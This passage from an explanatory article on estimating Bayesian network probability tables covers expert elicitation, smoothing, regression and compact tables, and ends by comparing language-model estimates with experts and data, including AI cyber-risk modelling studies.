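They also entered options that the teams had discussed in past meetings. Both methods placed the chosen options near the top, but often with very different probabilities. For one design, the weighted sum network gave a 70% chance of high value, while the ranked nodes network gave a 95% chance of medium value and a 5% chance of high value. The researchers measured these differences as the share of probability that would have to move between states for the two results to match. The median was 30% for features and 34% for designs, and the largest was 89%. A team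 that only wants a shortlist might not notice the difference, but one that uses the probabilities to calculate expected profits would.

This comparison somewhat favoured the weighted sum algorithm, because a specialist sat with the experts while they answered its questions, and they reviewed the resulting tables in the same session. For ranked nodes, the experts filled in spreadsheets remotely, and specialists then fitted the settings by computer. The experts' expectations were also opinions, not observed outcomes. Even so, the result agrees with an earlier one-expert comparison on software effort, which Perkusich and colleagues cite. There, the weighted sum algorithm gave the most accurate model and ranked nodes needed less elicitation.

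The questions were reasonably quick to answer. Collecting the weighted sum inputs took 93 minutes for six tables in the first network and 41 minutes for four tables in the second. The researchers didn't record comparable times for ranked nodes.

### Choosing a method

A modeller can also make a table smaller by changing the graph around it. Drury and colleagues reviewed such changes and tested five of them on the anxiety table in the cardiovascular network. Anxiety has four parents, and its table has 24 rows. They added up the error in the probability of anxiety over all the rows.

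| Change | Free numbers | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None (full table) | 24 | 0 |
| Drop the parent with least effect | 12 | 0.65 |
| Merge two parents into one yes/no variable | 8 | 0.51 |
| Merge all the parents into one yes/no variable | 2 | 1.27 |
| Give each parent a separate mechanism | 9 | 0.55 |
| Let some parents share a mechanism | 14 | 0.37 |

A total error of 0.51 averages about two percentage points per row. Anxiety is often improbable in this table, so two points can be a large part of the correct value. The review's text ranks separate mechanisms above merging two parents, but the scores show the opposite. These scores are best cases, because a computer chose each structure and its numbers to match the known table.

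Drury and colleagues recommend first dropping any parent that has little effect. The modeller can then look for parents that combine naturally, and try separate mechanisms before shared ones. They advise choosing a method for each table, because no single method is best for a whole network. They also advise combining changes to the graph with methods such as InterBeta where that helps.

Barons and colleagues suggest questions that can guide this choice. The modeller asks the experts whether some parents matter more than others, whether certain combinations have a stronger effect than their parts, and whether any special cases look completely different. If the experts answer no to all of these, two rows may be enough for InterBeta. If some parents matter more, parent weights are worth the extra questions. Strong combinations or special cases require the experts to judge more rows in full.

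The building firm's eight yes/no rows are few enough to ask about directly. The 27-row version is better suited to InterBeta or ranked nodes. In either case, the firm can test the formula by having the expert fill in one or two rows that it would otherwise calculate. Row 7 is a good row for testing noisy-OR because the permit delay and the contractor are most likely to interact there.

Experts should give their own judgements before seeing the calculated table. Barons and colleagues describe a tool that drafts a table from the importance of each parent and lets experts edit it. The experts changed relatively little of the draft, mainly because they were short of time or unsure of the relationships.

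## How do counting and regression fill a table from data, and where do they go wrong?

If the building firm has usable records, it can estimate the table from its past projects. The archive has 100 projects, but suppose that only 60 have complete records of the three troubles and the finish date. Sorted by row, they might look like this:

| Row | Troubles | Projects | Late | Share late | Standard error | Smoothed |
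|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | weather | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | contractor | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | contractor, weather | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | permit | 13 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 6 | permit, weather | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 | permit, contractor | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 8 | all three | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.50 |

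The share of late projects in a row is the maximum likelihood estimate of its probability, which means that no other value would make the firm's records more probable. The standard error shows how far chance typically moves such an estimate from the true probability. With a share p and n projects in the row, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 0.13 for row 5, so the true probability could easily be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.65. If it is 0.4, the firm would need about 96 projects in this row, or about 440 in all, to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Row 8 is so rare that the same precision would take about 14,000 projects in all if its true probability is 0.7.

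The formula fails in rows 4 and 6, which have one project each. It gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the firm could be certain that every project in row 6 finishes late. Row 8 has no projects, so the firm can't calculate a share. With only 60 projects, the firm should expect 0.36 of them in this row, and the chance of having none is about 70%.

*Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows how slowly more data helps. In tests on networks with 50 variables, about 9.8% of the probability in a counted row would have to move to match the true row when there were 4,096 cases, and about 2.4% when there were 65,536. Sixteen times as much data cut the error to about a quarter, as the square root in the formula would suggest.

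### Smoothing the counts

To avoid zeros and empty rows, a modeller can add some imaginary cases to each row before counting. With one imaginary late project and one imaginary punctual one, row 2 becomes

(1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

instead of 0.25. The last column of the table shows the results for all eight rows.

This is a Bayesian calculation. The imaginary cases stand for a prior, which describes what the modeller believed about the row before seeing any records. Heckerman gives the derivation for a variable with two states. If θ is the unknown probability of finishing late, the prior is a beta distribution, proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). The probability of seeing h late projects and t punctual ones is proportional to θ^h × (1 − θ)^t. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its average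 is

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

The prior's equivalent sample size is a + b, which is 2 in the example. A child with more than two states needs a Dirichlet distribution, which works the same way with one imaginary count for each state.

In *BayesInsights*, Kirbas, Sarro and Williams (2026) describe a network built this way at the financial data company Bloomberg. They had more than 2,000 responses to a survey of the company's software engineers. Each of the 20 questions was a candidate variable, such as time lost to obstacles or happiness at work. They counted how often each combination of answers occurred and smoothed the counts so that no rare combination had a probability of zero.

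Their formula adds α to the count for every state, and they call α the equivalent sample size, but a row with five states then has 5α imaginary cases. Buntine (1991), in *Theory Refinement on Bayesian Networks*, instead chooses one equivalent sample size for the whole table and divides it equally among the entries. The building table has 16 entries, so an equivalent sample size of 1 would add only 1/16 of a case to each, and row 2 would be 0.26 instead of 0.33. Modellers should check which convention their software uses before copying a setting from another network.

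Smoothing makes little difference when data are plentiful. In the tests with 50 variables, smoothed and unsmoothed tables were almost equally accurate even with 4,096 cases. Smoothing matters most in sparse rows, where the choice of prior also matters most. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026), a method for learning networks from sparse data, follows the standard rule of giving all states in an empty row equal probability. For row 8 that means 0.50, which comes entirely from the prior and is below the 0.67 for a project with only two of the three troubles.

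Dombowsky and Dunson (2025), in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage*, illustrate the problem with 25 cases spread over six rows. In one row, the event occurred in none of three cases. Its estimated probability is 0.20 after adding one imaginary case per state and 0.43 after adding ten per state. They point out that there is little practical guidance on how many to add, and that a number that improves one row can make another worse.

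They propose moving sparse rows towards an average learned from the other rows. In simulations with 100 cases and a single parent, their method had a typical error of 0.135 when the parent had ten states, compared with 0.160 for counting and 0.158 for ordinary smoothing. When the parent had two states, all the methods had an error of 0.06. For the building project, this approach would pull row 8 towards the overall rate of late projects, 23% (14 of 60). That rate is a sensible starting point for an unremarkable row, but it is too low for row 8, the worst combination in the table.

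Another remedy for an empty row is to ignore one of the parents. Cooper, Webb and Schmidt (2025), in *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing*, do this in their version of ordinary smoothing, and note that omitting this step is known to make the results much worse. If the firm ignores the weather, it can estimate row 8 from the three projects with both a permit delay and an inexperienced contractor. Two of the three were late, which gives 0.67. This is more plausible than 0.50 or 0.23, although it assumes that severe weather adds nothing to the chance of being late.

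A modeller may also know the direction of an effect. Row 4 has a share of zero because its only project finished on time, but the firm's experts may be sure that adding severe weather never lowers the risk. *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, by Feelders and van der Gaag, pools rows whose counts contradict such an ordering. Rows 2, 3 and 4 together have 3 late projects out of 13, so each row's share becomes 0.23. In the paper's experiments with a small medical network, using the directions of the effects improved the fit. The ordering doesn't help much with row 8, whose share must be at least as high as that of row 6, where the only project was late.

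### Using incomplete records

Each of the other 40 projects in the archive lacks at least one entry. Scutari (2019) warns in *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* that deleting incomplete cases can bias the estimates, depending on why the entries are missing. The usual alternative is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filling the gaps with probabilities and recalculating the table.

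Suppose a project had a permit delay and an experienced contractor and finished late, but nobody recorded the weather. It belongs to row 5 or row 6. Using the smoothed table and the 10% chance of severe weather, the probability that it belongs to row 6 is

(0.1 × 0.67) / (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 0.40) = 0.16

The method therefore counts it as 0.16 of a late project in row 6 and 0.84 of one in row 5. After dividing every incomplete project this way, it recalculates the table from the new counts, then repeats both steps with the new table until the numbers settle.

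The calculation assumes that the recorded data explain any pattern in the missing entries. If site managers record the weather only when it is bad, a blank entry nearly always means good weather, and 0.16 is far too high. Scutari reports that accuracy falls sharply in such cases. To see how much the gaps matter, the firm can assign all the projects with blank entries to one row and then all to the other, which gives a lower and upper bound for each probability.

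### A regression equation as a table

Logistic regression estimates the whole table at once. It works with the odds of a late finish, which are p / (1 − p), and takes their natural logarithm. If each trouble is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the equation for the building project is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × permit + b2 × contractor + b3 × weather

Software finds the four coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The modeller then fills in each row by entering its zeros and ones, adding up the right-hand side, and converting the total s back into a probability:

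p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose b0 is −2.20 and the coefficients for the permit, contractor and weather are 2.04, 1.25 and 1.67. For row 5, the total is −2.20 + 2.04 = −0.16, which gives a probability of 0.46. The other seven rows work the same way, so four numbers fill the table instead of eight, as with noisy-OR.

The equation can fill sparse rows because it combines evidence from different rows. All 17 projects with a permit delay help determine b1, whatever other troubles they had. A small archive still limits what regression can estimate, since only six of the 60 projects had severe weather.

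If the child has several states, the modeller can calculate a separate score for each state. Neil, Wallace and Korb (1999), in *Learning Bayesian Networks with Restricted Causal Interactions*, use the general form

P(state k) = e^(score k) / (sum of e^(score) over all the states)

where each score is a constant plus one term for each parent. For a project that can be on time, slightly late or very late, this takes eight free numbers, while the full table takes 16.

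Ordered states allow a simpler version with five numbers, in which each trouble multiplies the odds of any delay and the odds of a long delay by the same factor. A permit delay with a coefficient of 2.04 multiplies both odds by e^2.04, or about 7.7. If a project without troubles has a 10% chance of any delay and a 2% chance of a long one, a permit delay raises these to 46% and 14%. The row is then 0.54 for on time, 0.32 for a short delay and 0.14 for a long one. This version needs fewer numbers, but it can't describe a trouble that causes many short delays and no long ones.

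### The row nobody has observed

The coefficients in the example reproduce four rows of the noisy-OR table for the building project: 0.10 with no troubles, 0.46 with only a permit delay, 0.28 with only an inexperienced contractor, and 0.37 with only severe weather. The two rules give different values whenever two or more troubles occur together.

| Troubles | Noisy-OR | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
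| contractor, weather | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| permit, weather | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| permit, contractor | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| all three | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Noisy-OR multiplies the chances of avoiding a delay, while logistic regression multiplies the odds of having one. With no troubles, the odds of a delay are 1 to 9. A permit delay multiplies them by 7.7, an inexperienced contractor by 3.5 and severe weather by 5.3. All three together multiply them by about 142, giving odds of nearly 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

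The firm's records can't show which equation is right. Of 60 projects, about six should have more than one trouble. Noisy-OR implies that 3.4 of those six will be late on average, and the logistic equation implies 4.5, a difference that random variation could easily hide. The overall forecasts are also close, at 26% and 28%, because 90% of projects have at most one trouble. A firm that only wants the overall rate can use either equation. But if it has to decide whether to continue a project with all three troubles, its decision may depend on which equation the modeller chose.

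Whether two causes interact also depends on the scale. For a permit delay with an inexperienced contractor, the expert who filled in all eight rows gave 0.65, while noisy-OR gives 0.50. A logistic equation that matches the same expert's answers for no troubles and for single troubles gives 0.67, so these two causes have almost no interaction on the log-odds scale. For all three troubles, the equation gives 0.89, close to the expert's 0.85, but for a permit delay with severe weather it gives 0.72, compared with the expert's 0.60.

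Neil and colleagues argue for using the equation without interactions as a default. Of all the tables that match how often the child's states occur overall and with each parent separately, the one this equation produces has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least information beyond those frequencies. This is a reasonable way to choose a table when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence of how building projects behave when several things go wrong.

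### Leaving out an interaction

A modeller can represent an interaction by adding a term that counts only when both parents are present, such as b4 × permit × contractor. To match noisy-OR's 0.57 for those two troubles, b4 would have to be about −0.82. Adding a term for every pair and one for all three troubles brings the equation to eight coefficients. It can then reproduce any table, but it no longer reduces the number of values to estimate.

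If the modeller leaves out an interaction that matters, the error spreads to other rows. Ignoring the weather, suppose that 20% of projects finish late unless they have both a permit delay and an inexperienced contractor, in which case 80% do. A logistic equation without an interaction term, fitted to unlimited data, gives the following results:

| Troubles | True probability | Fitted probability |
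|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| permit | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| contractor | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The equation makes each trouble look harmful by itself and greatly understates the danger of having both. More records would only make the firm more confident in the wrong numbers. Comparing the fitted probabilities with the counts would reveal the problem if the records include enough projects with both troubles.

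With many parents, there are too many possible interactions to try them all by hand. Zou, Pensar and Roos use the lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, so the data determine which combinations remain. They report better predictions from limited data. However, the lasso can't detect an interaction in a combination that never occurred, so the equation for row 8 still depends on an assumption.

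### When the fit runs to infinity

Suppose all four projects in row 2 had finished late instead of one. Within rows 1 and 2, severe weather would then predict a late finish perfectly, a problem statisticians call separation. Each increase in the weather coefficient, say from 4 to 6 or from 6 to 8, makes the four late finishes more probable, so the best fit is an infinite coefficient and a probability of 1. Software may report an enormous coefficient or stop at an arbitrary one.

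Interaction terms make this more likely. If the firm added every possible interaction, its equation would need infinite coefficients to match rows 4 and 6, which each have only one project and therefore a share of 0 or 1.

A penalty on large coefficients solves the technical problem. It is equivalent to a prior belief that the coefficient is probably near zero. If that belief follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the value Neil and colleagues used, the probability in row 2 is 0.89 instead of 1. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.54. The stronger penalty also raises the estimate for row 1 from 0.10 to 0.16, because the weather then accounts for fewer of the late projects.

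Modellers often choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Cooper and colleagues found that this worked badly for sparse tables. A fixed penalty did better on 41 of 50 data sets, measured by log loss, which gives heavy weight to confident wrong predictions. They attribute this to many coefficients depending on very few cases, which makes the test results too erratic to guide the choice. The firm would do better to try two or three reasonable penalties and see which rows change.

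### Records of the wrong projects

Selection bias arises when a case's chance of being recorded depends on its outcome. Suppose 40 of 100 projects in row 5 run late, clients abandon half of those, and the archive contains only completed buildings. The firm then finds 20 late projects among 80 and puts 0.25 in the table instead of 0.40. Adding more projects from the same archive won't correct the estimate, because the abandoned ones will still be missing.

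Logistic regression has an advantage if the archive loses the same share of late projects in every row, because only b0 changes. Losing half of them halves the odds of a late project in every row, which lowers b0 by ln 2, or 0.69. In that case, if the firm knows how many projects its clients abandoned, it can correct the whole table by adding 0.69 to b0.

The correction fails if the losses depend on the troubles. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.10 in row 1 and 0.25 in row 3, so that an inexperienced contractor triples the odds of finishing late. If clients abandon half of the late projects only when the contractor is inexperienced, the share of late projects in row 3 falls to 0.14. Inexperience then appears to multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the firm might conclude that it can safely hire cheaper contractors.

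Even complete records can give the wrong probabilities if they come from elsewhere. Suppose researchers fit the same equation to hospital projects, where 30% finish late without any of the three troubles. A permit delay multiplies the odds by 7.7 there too, but the probability in row 5 is 0.77 instead of 0.46, because hospitals start from a higher risk. A firm that builds offices could keep the researchers' coefficients for the three troubles and estimate b0 from its own records. With a starting risk of 0.10, estimated from the 30 projects in row 1, the probability in row 5 becomes 0.46.

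This approach assumes that the troubles multiply the odds by the same amounts in both places. The firm can partly check this against its own 13 projects in row 5, of which 38% were late. That is well within one standard error of 46%, but with so few projects, so are many other values.

### Predictors that differ from the network's parents

A published equation often includes variables that the network lacks. Suppose a study finds that a permit delay raises the probability of finishing late from 0.1 to 0.5 in small projects and from 0.5 to 0.9 in large ones. The delay multiplies the odds by nine in both cases. If half of the firm's projects are large and its network has no variable for size, the correct probabilities are the averages, 0.3 without a delay and 0.7 with one. Between these averages, the odds rise by a factor of only 5.4. If the firm started from 0.3 and multiplied the odds by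 nine, it would get a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.70.

The discrepancy arises even though large projects are no more likely than small ones to have permit delays. It comes from averaging probabilities and then converting the average to odds, so a more careful study would not remove it. The firm can either add project size to the network or use the equation to calculate the probability for each size and average the results.

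The same name can also mean different things in the data and in the network. In a study, "inexperienced" might describe a contractor whose company is less than five years old, while the firm uses the word for one that has never built an office block. Correcting for this requires some information about how the two definitions overlap. The safest solution is to change the network's definition to the one in the data, if that definition still serves the firm's purpose.

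Continuous variables raise a similar problem, because a table needs a limited number of states. Suppose the firm counts any permit more than 30 days late as a permit delay. If half of these delays are short, with a 30% chance of a late finish, and half are long, with a 62% chance, the average for row 5 is 0.46. If the permit office then clears its backlog and four out of five delays are short, the correct average falls to 0.36. The 0.46 in the table is then out of date, even though a delay of any given length has the same effect as before.

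More states would reduce this error but leave fewer cases in each row. If the firm graded each trouble on three levels, its 60 projects would be spread over 27 rows, or about two per row. With regression, the firm can instead fit the equation to the actual number of days and then calculate an average probability for each state. This uses all the detail in the records, but it assumes that the log-odds rise steadily with the length of the delay. If the risk jumps when the firm misses the summer building season, the modeller should put a boundary between states at that point.

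### Coefficients from separate studies

A modeller who finds no study of all three troubles and instead takes one coefficient from each of several studies can count the same effect twice. Suppose that in another city half the contractors are inexperienced, and they finish late 60% of the time, compared with 20% for experienced ones. Permit delays affect 80% of the inexperienced contractors' projects and 20% of the others, but have no effect of their own on whether a project finishes late.

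A study of contractors alone will correctly find that inexperience multiplies the odds of a late finish by six. A study of permits alone will find, also correctly, that 52% of projects with delayed permits finish late, compared with 28% of the others, so a delay multiplies the odds by 2.8. But if the firm starts from a probability of 0.20 and applies both factors, it will get 0.81 for projects with both an inexperienced contractor and a delayed permit, when the true figure is 0.60.

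Studies that adjust for different variables can also give conflicting coefficients for the same trouble, and averaging them doesn't produce the coefficient the network needs. Taking a complete equation from one study that includes most of the parents is better than assembling one from several studies. If the firm has only separate studies, it can treat each finding as a constraint on the finished table, as in Druzdzel and van der Gaag's method.

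### Do compact tables need less data?

Noisy-OR and logistic regression make a table compact by filling many rows from a few numbers. Another kind of compact table gives several rows the same probability. For example, the firm could list rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 separately and use one default probability for every project with two or more troubles. Three of the firm's five projects of this kind were late, so the default would be 0.60. A decision tree is more flexible because it can group the rows differently in each branch.

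Friedman and Goldszmidt (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure*, compared full tables with two more compact forms, default tables and decision trees. They generated between 500 and 16,000 cases from three networks that experts had built, then had a program relearn the networks from those cases. Both compact forms needed fewer cases than full tables to reach a given accuracy. Default tables did better than trees with up to about 8,000 cases. Beyond that, trees did better on two of the networks.

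Their program also learned the graph, so part of the gain came from finding better arrows. The gain was smaller when they kept the graph learned with full tables and changed only the tables. Default tables then reduced the KL divergence from the true distribution by 7% for a network about carpal tunnel syndrome, with 1,000 cases, and by 21% for a network about jet turbines, with 4,000 cases. These figures are more relevant to the building firm, which has already settled its graph.

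Noisy-OR can also be learned from records, and Oniśko and colleagues (2001) proposed it for small data sets in medicine. *A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations* (2020) tests how much data this takes when the true table follows the rule. These are the median KL divergences between the learned and true tables:

| Parents | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
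|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Even with the correct formula, 100 cases are too few for a reliable table with five parents. The estimation method also matters. In the same setting, an expectation-maximisation algorithm had a divergence of 4.91, nearly five times as large.

Neil and colleagues tested logistic equations on six real data sets of 101 to 12,960 cases. The true tables were unknown, so they measured how well the learned networks predicted cases held back from the fitting. Networks with logistic equations predicted better than networks with full tables on all six data sets, but the improvement was never more than about 4% and was sometimes not statistically significant.

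The largest data set, about applications to nursery schools, has 12,960 cases, but only one for each combination of the eight attributes that determine the outcome. A full table for the outcome would need more than 50,000 probabilities, with a single case to support each row. The logistic network used 99 numbers. Its predictions were only 0.1% better than those of the network with full tables, which had a different graph that did not require such a large table.

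In another data set, schoolchildren ranked grades, sports, looks and money by their importance for popularity. Because each rank can be used only once, the answers depend on each other in a way that an equation without interactions can't represent. The best network for these records used full tables for some variables and logistic equations for others, depending on which gave the shorter combined description of the table and the data.

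A more recent comparison by Cooper and colleagues covers 50 data sets, 28 of which have fewer than 1,000 cases. Their equation includes interactions of every order but penalises all the coefficients, so that weak effects shrink towards zero. They compared it with smoothing that adds one imaginary case per state. The equation's advantage grew with the number of parents. It had the lower log loss on 30 data sets when each variable could have at most two parents, and on 41 when the limit was four.

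Using one imaginary case for smoothing probably exaggerates the equation's gain. Cooper and colleagues chose one because it generally worked best, but their results for networks with up to four parents show that two or five worked better. Against a simpler version of their equation, smoothing won on 14 data sets with one imaginary case, 20 with two and 21 with five. The equation still won more often, but a modeller who already uses smoothing could get part of the improvement by increasing the number of imaginary cases. The tests also measured how well each network predicted one chosen variable, not how accurate every row was.

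Recent networks often combine several kinds of table. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses full tables for diseases such as asthma and pneumonia, noisy-OR for symptoms such as a cough, which several diseases can cause independently, and logistic regression for whether the doctor prescribes antibiotics. An expert supplied the graph, and the program learned the numbers for each variable separately from simulated patient records. *Enhancing Bayesian Networks Through Logistic Regression* (Vomlel, 2026) applies logistic regression to a network about divisions in Czech society, where full tables would grow too quickly as variables gained parents.

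## Can language models stand in for the experts?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. The text covers medicine, engineering, law and many other fields, so a model can produce a probability for almost any row of any table. If these probabilities were good enough, the building firm could fill its table in minutes, without an interviewer or an archive.

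### Asking for a row

The modeller can ask the language model one question per entry. For row 5, the modeller describes the variables, defines "late", and asks for the probability that a project finishes late given a permit delay, an experienced contractor and no severe weather. The modeller then asks separately for the probability that the same project finishes on time. If the answers are 0.50 and 0.75, the modeller rescales them to 0.40 and 0.60. The building project needs 16 such questions. Asking for a whole row at once halves that number, but the modeller can then no longer check the two answers against each other.

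The modeller can also ask the language model each question several times and average the answers, which vary because the model generates text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. To vary the answers further, the modeller can begin each prompt with a persona, a short description of the person the model should answer as, such as a site manager or an insurer. In a simulated Delphi panel, personas replace the experts, and another copy of the model summarises their estimates and reasons between rounds.

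### Eighty published networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on 80 networks from the bnRep collection. They gave eight language models each network's graph and a description of its variables, then compared the tables each model produced with the published ones. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

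They measured error with KL divergence in two ways. The first gives the error of the whole network:

network error = sum over all rows of P(row) × KL(row)

where P(row) is how often that combination of parent states arises. The second is a plain average over all the rows. In the building project, row 8 would have a weight of only 0.006 in the first measure but 1/11 in the second, since the child has eight rows and the three parents have one each. A model could therefore do well on the first measure while being badly wrong about the rarest combinations.

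Asking the model for one table entry at a time worked best overall. It beat a table of equal probabilities, which beat both random numbers and the answers to questions with the variable names swapped at random. Using the model's internal probabilities for the next word did worse than random numbers. Asking for a whole row at once was less accurate overall than asking for single entries, and most models did worse this way than equal probabilities when every row counted equally. Repeating a question up to five times made little difference, probably because the researchers had set the temperature low. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first didn't help.

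A modeller would have needed to count at least 30 cases drawn from the true network to match the median error of the tables made by asking language models one question per entry. This comparison favours the language models, because the researchers did not smooth the counts and KL divergence heavily penalises zeros. With their settings, assigning a probability of zero to a state whose true probability is 10% gives a divergence about four times as large as assigning it 50%.

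Results also varied by field. Engineering had the most networks and was the field closest to the building project. The OpenAI models did well there, but the others did worse than assigning equal probabilities. Most models did poorly in social and environmental science.

The results so far measure agreement with published tables, which came from data, experts or artificial examples. Nafar and colleagues also tested networks against recorded outcomes, using them to predict one variable from the others in nine real data sets. The scores below are averages for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. One set of networks used a graph found by a search program, and the other used naive Bayes, a simple star-shaped graph.

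| Source of the tables | Searched graph | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 10 cases | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 cases and GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 20 cases | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 20 cases and GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All training cases | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All training cases and GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 |

By itself, GPT-4o predicted worse than tables counted from ten cases, but it was more useful as a prior. In pooled results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the prior significantly improved predictions with ten cases (p = 0.013 and 0.002 for the two kinds of graph) and with 20 (p = 0.041 and 0.048), but not with all the training data. The results for 20 cases are fragile because the tests were one-tailed and treated three models' scores on the same nine data sets as separate evidence.

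The prior can also make results worse. On one data set of 69 cases, tables estimated by counting ten cases scored 0.97 with the graph found by search, and adding GPT-4o's answers as a prior lowered the score to 0.91.

In the tests on published networks, the model's answers were a better prior than equal probabilities at every sample size. The researchers gave this prior very little weight, equivalent to a tenth of a case per row when they had ten cases. A single real case in a row would almost override it, so most of its advantage must have come from rows with no cases, which are where the building firm most needs help.

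Some of the published tables may have been in the models' training text, since most of the networks come from papers published between 2020 and 2024. Wholesale copying is unlikely, because a model that had memorised the tables would easily have beaten estimates made from 30 cases. Partial recall is harder to rule out. In medicine, most models did better than equal probabilities even without descriptions of the variables. Nafar and colleagues take this as a sign of subject knowledge, but exposure to the papers in training could produce the same result, and it would not help with a firm's unpublished network.

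### Simulated experts in models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a language model to fill networks where no suitable records existed. They built nine models of how AI could help attackers, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and ran each as a Bayesian network. A parent variable represents the AI's ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve in a standard hacking test. Its children include the probability that each step of an attack succeeds. The expected yearly damage is

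attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated these quantities for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. Such a study takes weeks or months. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that few people are expert in both AI and a particular field of risk.

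The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security experts. These personas estimated the effects of AI in all nine scenarios. The researchers ran only one round, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For the number of attackers and other open-ended quantities, its estimates were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these quantities, so halving both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker cuts the expected damage to a quarter. In some cases, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated panel did.

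The human experts also gave wider ranges, especially for AI more capable than any that existed. The simulated experts agreed more closely with one another, and their uncertainty did not grow with the AI's capability. They were also sometimes incoherent, expecting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a number that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently without noticing.

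In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges these experts gave. Where the starting estimate had a long tail of very damaging attacks, the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrow, symmetrical range, which lowered the average.

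The comparison measures only agreement with nine people on one scenario. Nobody has recorded outcomes that could show which panel was closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Testing a simulated panel against known results

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested estimates against known answers. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests, hid one rate at a time, and asked five language-model personas to estimate it from the other rates and a description of each agent. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average estimate was off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Using the average of the other agents' rates as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two models with publicly available weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1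 and Claude Opus 4.1, but Llama-4 Maverick did clearly worse on one test.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain these results. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for the success rates on one test without showing it any others, its error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points.

This is evidence of accuracy on a fairly easy kind of question, similar to estimating one row of the building table after seeing the true frequencies in the other seven. The personas answered in a single round, so the test doesn't show whether exchanging reasons makes them more accurate. Their ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

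In a separate comparison, Lorenz and Fritz tested full two-round panels of language models against human panels. Two human panels in an earlier study of AI-assisted malware had differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them and Claude Opus 4.1 within 13. Because the human panels disagreed so much, a model's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

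They also repeated the ransomware study. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on open-ended quantities. These are the medians for the most capable AI:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower numbers than the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. So a modeller can't correct for the difference by assuming that language models are always too cautious.

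### A survey of invented customers

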